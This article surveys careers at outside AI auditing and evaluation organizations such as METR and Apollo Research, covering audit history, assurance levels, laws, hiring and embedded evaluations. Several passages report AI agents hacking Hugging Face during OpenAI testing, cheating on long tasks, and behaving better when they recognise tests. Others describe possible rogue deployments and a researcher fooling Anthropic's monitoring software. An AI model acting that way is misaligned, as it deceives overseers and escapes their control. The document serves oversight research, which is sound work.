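# Careers at third-party AI auditing and model evaluation organizations

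## Where the role of outside AI auditor came from

Third-party AI auditors and evaluators are outside organizations that test advanced AI models or check how AI companies manage the risks of those models. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. They examine frontier AI companies, also called labs, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The occupation is young, and its methods come partly from academics and journalists who began testing hiring software and face recognition from the outside in the 2010s, and partly from older trades such as financial auditing and product testing.

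### Audits, evaluations and who performs them

Many industries classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same convention to AI. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as an internal AI ethics team might. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner does the checking or hires someone to do it, as when a city tests face recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific job of auditing, usually against a set standard. The company often chooses and pays that body, so some people reserve the word "external" for overseers who have no job or contract with the company. Journalists and academics fit that description, but by convention their investigations do not count as audits.

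A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An audit reaches a conclusion about a stated standard or claim. The auditor might ask whether the company ran the cyberattack test it described, and whether it followed its own rule about when to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term, verification, for confirming a single claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An audit can use both evaluation and verification. At the end of 2025, most outside work on frontier models was still evaluation, and the paper found comparatively little attention to how the companies govern risk.

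### What the first outsiders ran into

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces AI auditing as a research field to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and others. Later studies examined narrow systems. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* showed that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the vendors soon improved them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face recognition for years before measuring differences between demographic groups. It then found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

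Outside auditors took some legal risk. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers advertisements, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. Anyone who scraped a website for data also risked liability under US anti-hacking law. Outsiders also had trouble finding something to audit, because organizations rarely disclose where they use algorithms.

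Audits done at a company's invitation also had limits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently test its data or models. HireVue managed the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring vendor, helped frame the questions that its auditors would ask.

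Raji and colleagues compared AI auditing with audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields. They looked at how each system chooses audit targets, keeps auditors independent, gives them access, trains and accredits them, and acts on what they find. Every system they compared gave auditors some privileged access to confidential information. They read this as refuting the objection that trade secrets rule out access to AI systems.

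The evidence from particular fields is uneven, but it points to specific design choices:

- **Finance.** Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold Enron consulting services and feared losing a lucrative client. After the company collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors themselves. One study found better audits among firms that the board could inspect than among firms that it could not.
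- **Environment.** In a two-year randomized trial, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the firm under audit.
- **Health.** Unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care than announced ones. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the buildings cleaner during inspection periods. Food safety inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial of training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

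The paper's main argument is therefore that requiring audits achieves little by itself. If the company picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and has little obligation afterwards, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one. It can also help a company deflect criticism. Clearview AI advertised 100 percent accuracy using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but did not address the legal challenges to how it had collected its photographs. The case against relying on audits alone rests largely on analogy, since the trials concerned other industries. The paper also acknowledges that its survey is selective and that the design features may depend on one another. For example, access may matter only when the auditor is independent.

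Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the lead author, had already turned this diagnosis into a policy proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). A national incident reporting system would collect reports of harm and show auditors where to look first. An independent oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the audits. Regulators would then obtain company data for certified auditors, who would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could run much of this, because it already had legal access to company information, an incident database and a process for vetting auditors. The 2022 paper models the board on the PCAOB and adds a register of audit results, which the public or vetted applicants could read at least in summary.

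Nobody at that point knew how many people such a board would have to certify. In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, published what they call the first comprehensive field scan. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organizations that carried out algorithmic audits or did directly relevant work, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed 10 industry leaders. The term "audit" turned out to be so loosely defined that outsiders could hardly check a company's claim to have had one. The scan made six recommendations:

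- compulsory independent audits against clear standards
- notice to people about whom an algorithm makes decisions
- disclosure of key findings for peer review
- attention to real-world harm, with standard ways to report it
- direct involvement of those most likely to suffer the harm
- evaluation, and possibly accreditation, of auditors

The survey covered people working in or near AI auditing, who stand to gain from compulsory audits. Their support for a proposal is therefore better evidence that auditors want it than that it would work.

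### One language model, three audits

Most of these studies concerned systems built for one task, such as screening applicants. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks. One company trains it and many others adapt it, so an auditor who examines only the finished product misses how the developer chose the training data, while examining the model alone doesn't show what a bank or a hospital will do with it. Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the developer, the model and the application, all by independent outsiders. One of the four authors, Jonas Schuett, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute then based in Oxford.

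Suppose a company trains a language model, and a software firm later uses it to build an assistant that answers patients' questions. The governance audit examines the company. Auditors review how it manages quality and risk, compile a chronological record of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and identify who is responsible for what. This audit requires the deepest access, to staff, premises, documents and training data. The full report goes to the company's management and directors. Selected parts go to regulators and to the software firm, which learns what the model is for and how the company tested it.

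The model audit takes place before anyone adapts the model. The paper suggests measuring at least four properties: performance, robustness to unexpected or hostile input, the difficulty of extracting private training data, and truthfulness. To measure truthfulness, an auditor could run TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and report a percentage. The auditor needs access to the model's parameters and training data but not to the company's internal processes. The auditor then reports the model's limitations to the software firm, cautioning that a strong TruthfulQA score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialized field such as the patient assistant's.

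The application audit covers the assistant itself. In one part, auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer intended. In the other, they assess the product's effects on different groups of users, regardless of its purpose, before launch and continuously afterwards. They can usually do this by querying the product and reading public documents. The developer receives their logs for the next redesign of the model, and in a later governance audit, auditors check that the developer has some way of using them.

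The paper acknowledges that concepts like truthfulness and fairness are hard to measure, and that a benchmark may not capture the concept it is named after. It also acknowledges that some risk remains after any audit, and that a malicious user needs only one weakness while the developer must guard against all of them. The paper leaves open who should conduct the audits, listing private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organizations as candidates. It warns that a single organization may lack all the necessary skills, because governance audits require knowledge of corporate management and model audits require knowledge of machine learning.

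In their 2023 paper, Mökander and colleagues hold that an audit of a language model is feasible only if the company and auditor collaborate, since the company has much of the expertise and all of the access. But Raji and colleagues had earlier treated the "cooperative audit" at Pymetrics as an example of compromised independence. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this concern but don't resolve it. Much depends on what the company and auditor agree before the work starts, which the three-layer scheme barely covers.

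### Levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the nonprofit exists to promote external audits of frontier models. The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* came out the same month. Four of its co-authors are from GovAI, which lists the paper among its publications. Others work at METR and Apollo Research, which would do the auditing the paper proposes.

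Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because an audit of a single product can be correct and still mislead. A flagship product may be under control while the company runs a riskier model internally, or someone may change the product's filters a week after the audit. They also want auditors to state how much confidence a finding deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

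| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What could escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, internal records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
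| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to look anywhere | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Unknown evasion techniques; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |

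At AAL-1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The AAL-1 finding relies heavily on what the company chose to tell the auditor, and an audit at either level would not expose deliberate deception by the company. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties have strong incentives to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety standards between the United States and China.

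The paper recommends that every frontier AI company meet at least AAL-1, and that the few with the most advanced models soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. It judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty."

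### Law and voluntary pledges in December 2026

Outside audits first became mandatory for narrow uses of AI. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires them for systems that inform employment decisions. For frontier models, American states have relied mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. New York State's RAISE Act is similar. Brundage has criticized both laws in an interview, summarized in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that both laws cover misuse and unintended model behavior only in part, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

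In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that included annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 9, 2026, he signed two narrower laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 provides criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits, which assess internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards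 were still developing.

The provisions that Xinhua describes regulate who may audit, not whether companies must submit to audits, as the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests. Demand for covered audits will depend on what other state laws require, which is still changing. On November 18 the state released what *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

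European law comes closer to Raji's idea of access backed by a regulator. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access on their behalf. The Commission decides whether to use this power. Companies can also sign a 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to outside evaluation of their highest-risk models, with some exceptions, including one for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

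At the federal level in the United States, outside assessment depends on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start."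 Neither account mentions a minimum depth for the external audit, so a company could plausibly comply with a few weeks of AAL-1 work on one model.

Frontier AI still has no full equivalent of the oversight board Raji proposed. California's registry comes closest to the board's certifying role, and the state has until 2029 to open it. No American body yet inspects the work of frontier AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accountants' work.

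## What the jobs involve, who offers them and how people are hired

The two best-known evaluators each employ a few dozen people, mostly researchers and engineers. Frontier AI still has no agreed auditing standard, so these employees spend much of their time working out how to test models. METR has even said that it was not an auditor.

### The employers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a charitable nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She thought a neutral outside organization should develop AI evaluations. According to TIME, she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside it. The group began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization under its present name in December 2023.

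METR gets almost all of its money from donors and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It names the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences among its donors. It has taken no funding from AI companies, although they give it a great deal of free model usage. On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In November 2026, its website listed at least 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff.

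METR's early reputation came from testing GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic. It later corrected people who took this for auditing, writing, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." METR did the work under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect release decisions. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the final version that OpenAI released. METR described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations and said its priority was developing methods that any evaluator could use.

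METR's role has since moved much closer to auditing. It published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, and four more reviews of Anthropic risk reports between March and November 2026. In these reviews, METR examines the company's argument and publishes its own conclusion, which it had no right to do in the early pilots. It also published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate that same month. METR still calls its reviews and tests evaluations, investigations and assessments.

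Apollo Research, based in London, started in 2023 and specializes in scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment and make a profit but commits to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, whose size Apollo did not announce. Philanthropists still pay for part of its research and policy work. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *About* page listed 37 staff, 27 of them technical.

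Apollo Research also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. The customers are companies that use such agents, so Apollo now has jobs like those at a software startup. In 2026 it advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, a title that usually means working directly with customers.

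Other employers are more specialized. Transluce is a nonprofit lab led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2026 its researchers reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). The effect was small on average, but it could distort tests run from inside an AI company. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risks, and the company Goodfire studies how models work internally. Commercial entrants include the consulting firm Accenture.

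A specialist can sometimes contribute without joining an evaluation organization. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how experts try a model on real tasks from their own field and report on its abilities.

### The work, from tests to testimony

Someone who builds tests has to find a task that reveals a particular danger. At Apollo, that might be a situation where a model could gain something by deceiving its user. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. By mid-2026, AI agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also gave agents eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

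Good test material can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. Elicitation means drawing out everything the model can do, for example by rewriting prompts, connecting the model to software or fine-tuning it. Because METR could not fine-tune GPT-4, a failed test was little evidence of what the model could do after further training. Much of this work is repetitive and fast. In a hiring round at the end of 2025, Apollo Research wanted an engineer to run a set of evaluations every couple of weeks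 on models from the major labs.

Staff then read the transcripts, which record what a model did and often its reasoning, because a score alone can mislead. When METR examined apparently successful runs on long tasks, it found that agents had cheated in some of them. Models can also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research has changed what many of its researchers do. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, it prioritized studying how scheming arises during training over evaluations, which it said cannot show what the next generation of models will do. According to its *Reducing the risk*, evaluations remain a large part of its work, and it now intends to focus mainly on embedded ones, for which staff work inside an AI company for a period.

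Writing a risk assessment means combining all this evidence into a judgment about a company or an industry. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. METR assessed what those models could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

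Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore judged that current models would have great difficulty evading the monitors, because the companies can read the models' reasoning. The report gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misbehavior, and used real incidents, some of which companies had reported privately.

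Engineers run the systems this research depends on. In March 2026, METR advertised for an engineer to manage cloud systems that run many thousands of isolated software environments at once (METR, 2026). The engineer would deploy Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK government, and Hawk, METR's own software for running Inspect at scale. They would also help with user accounts and technical support, as is common in small organizations.

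Security is part of the job because evaluators hold confidential information from several competing companies. METR disclosed on August 31, 2026, that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believed they had not accessed any sensitive information.

Policy staff explain the technical findings to governments. Apollo's policy team focuses on loss of control over AI, companies' internal use of their own models, and automated AI research. At the end of 2025, Apollo advertised for a specialist in Washington to manage its relations with US intelligence agencies. In the same hiring round, it advertised its first full-time legal post, covering British, American and European law. As of May 2026, it planned to open a Washington office in June.

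### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in outside researchers while it was still investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the researchers worked.

The team consisted of Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, working as a contractor for METR. The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The team did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI was investigating and fixing the problem properly.

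The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. After the team's first report, OpenAI invited it back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. The team pointed out in its second report that the data might be incomplete, so OpenAI provided much more, and the team returned on August 15 and 16. METR published the final report on August 26.

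On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

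Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

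In one simple check, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, to find out how much data was missing. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message activity. Talking to OpenAI's staff also helped. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a word in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

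METR took no payment, but over the six days it used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. METR estimates that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. The $71 million METR raised in 2026 would pay for at most seven such investigations.

### Hiring and pay

Both organizations rely heavily on work samples when hiring. According to METR's *Careers* page in November 2026, candidates go through some combination of coding screens, take-home tests and interviews, and usually an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial, subject to visa rules, and covers their travel. The trial used to be longer. A general application form that METR first posted in January 2023 describes a trial lasting one to four weeks.

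Apollo Research advertised an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* post in October 2025. The interviews closely resembled the job and included no general coding puzzles. Apollo advised applicants to prepare by building their own evaluations in Inspect, which is useful advice for people outside the field because the software is free and they can show the evaluations to employers.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
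|---|---|---|
| Hiring steps | Some combination of coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioral interviews, and a trial of about two days (November 2026) | Screening interview, take-home test of about 2.5 hours, three technical interviews, final interview with the chief executive (October 2025) |
| Advertised salary | $285,548–$428,581 for a cloud infrastructure engineer (March 2026) | £100,000–£200,000, or about $135,000–$270,000, for an evaluations scientist or engineer (October 2025) |
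| Experience | At least eight years with cloud infrastructure, for that post | No formal background or industry experience required |
| Place of work | Berkeley | London, in person |
| Visas | Can probably sponsor an H-1B visa outside the annual quota | Can sponsor UK visas |

The salaries are not directly comparable, since the METR post required long experience and the two jobs are in different cities. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. Barnes has explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work at those labs, because it has to judge increasingly complex arguments about the safety of models.

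Apollo's posts have no formal requirements, but they are not entry-level. Apollo asked for people who had designed and run experiments, could test alternative explanations for a result, and wrote well about science. They also needed strong software engineering skills, mainly in Python, and experience in steering language models. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from leading PhD programs, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors.

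Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A three-person team like the one at OpenAI is far too small to meet that standard. Auditors who adopted it would need many kinds of engineers as well as evaluation specialists.

### The advice from 80,000 Hours

Many people come across this career through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on using a career to do good. In 2023 it listed third-party auditing and evaluation as one of six categories of work in AI governance, but knew of few openings. Its case for the work was mainly that governments might one day make evaluations of AI models compulsory, and people who had learned the technical skills early could then be in a good position. Governments often rely on private auditors because they lack the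 expertise or the money to hire it. 80,000 Hours also saw a need for people with experience in both industry and government, who could manage relations between the two.

By 2026 the advice had become more confident. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* review recommends policy work that draws on technical knowledge, and counts auditors among the main employers. It argues that the success of an AI policy often depends on technical details, such as what a model evaluation can and cannot show, and that too few people in policy understand them. It names METR as a leader in auditing what models can do and expects this category of employer to grow as governments regulate AI. It lists Apollo Research separately, under "other nonprofits", although Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board called Apollo a "research and auditing organisation"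 and listed four open roles there.

The expected growth has begun, but it is only partly due to regulation. Much of it has come from donors, investors and voluntary arrangements. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both increasing their work with outside evaluators. Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements more easily than from legal duties, so individual jobs are not necessarily secure even as their number grows.

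The review warns that technical governance jobs pay much less than industry jobs for the same skills, and that the gap widens with seniority. It also warns that these jobs are less secure, especially when they depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts. Both warnings cover think tanks and government offices as well as evaluators. The warning about pay seems to apply less to METR's base salaries than to most jobs in the review, though comparing base salaries leaves out the equity that AI companies offer.

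80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that also supports work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made the grant described in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. The recommendation therefore comes from an adviser that shares a funder with Apollo Research, one of the employers it lists.

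## Access to AI companies and independence from them

An outside evaluator can learn more about a model by working closely with the company that built it, but the company then controls more of what the evaluator sees and publishes. Until recently, most evaluators tested finished models shortly before release. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams from METR and Apollo Research work inside the companies, on terms that handle this trade-off differently.

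### What evaluators learn and what they give up

Anyone with an account can test a model that a company has released. Testers can look for dangerous abilities or false statements, and they don't need the company's permission to publish what they find. But the public already has the model by then. Testers also can't see how the company uses more advanced models internally, and the company can close their accounts.

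A company can give an evaluator a checkpoint, a saved version of a model, before release, while there is still time to fix any problems the evaluator finds. In exchange, the evaluator usually accepts a nondisclosure agreement and a deadline that depends on the release date. Some evaluators have had less than a week to test a model. Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill, because a company that dislikes a report can give its next model to someone else. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, outside evaluators lack the time and model access that rigorous testing requires.

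In black-box testing, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need more access than this. With white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and internal calculations, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper, adds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that looking inside a model can help explain its behavior, which makes a claim of safety more credible.

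Much of the material evaluators use is available only inside AI companies. For a review that METR published in October 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Inside access also lets evaluators test a company's own defenses. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

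Evaluators who work inside AI companies give up some freedom to publish, because much of what they read is confidential. Evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass the test. Evaluators who work on company equipment probably find it harder to keep their questions private.

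### Apollo's case for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for working inside a company instead of testing only the final checkpoint:

- Companies often use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor.
- The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
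- Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better during them.

Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development.

Companies can also benefit from giving outsiders access. A developer may have good evidence that its training did not encourage scheming but be unwilling to publish it. According to Apollo Research, an outsider can examine the evidence and report only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that a specialist can apply its expertise in scheming across several developers. This works only if several of them give it access.

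Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or disprove each one, and publish the result. For example, if OpenAI claimed that its training did not reward a model for undermining human control, an evaluator would examine the training data, the records of changes to the training and several checkpoints. This gives both sides a definite question, but it could miss a serious risk if the developer makes no claim about it. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

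Apollo stands to gain work from this argument, but support for embedding extends well beyond the evaluators. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Joy Buolamwini and Miles Brundage. The letter asks every frontier AI company to accept at least five conditions:

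- The evaluator has full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on its findings.
- The company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
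- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding would survive them.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator may not meet the letter's first condition, because the two companies announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created a similar conflict.

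### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access to internal tools, documents and staff, close to what its own risk assessors have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive internal access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, Anthropic did hold a veto over METR's October 20 review of a section of the company's August risk report.

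OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person project with "scoped rules of access." The table compares this project with METR's employee-like access and with an earlier METR project at Anthropic that assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

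| | METR's research assessment at Anthropic | METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | August 12 to October 29 | Announced October 15, ongoing | Announced November 16, four months |
| Team | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal data and interviews; no use of unreleased models; Anthropic could decline requests | Internal tools and systems, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; researchers who can explain them |
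| Questions | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research; METR controlled its methods | Broad: safety commitments, incidents, models and how Anthropic trains them | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine human control |
| Conclusions | METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk | No Anthropic veto | Two public reports; OpenAI cannot seek a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable |
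| Redaction | Any nonpublic information; METR could disclose that this had happened and whether it mattered | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

Under the OpenAI pilot, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule could matter a great deal, because conversations with staff cleared up basic misunderstandings in the Hugging Face investigation.

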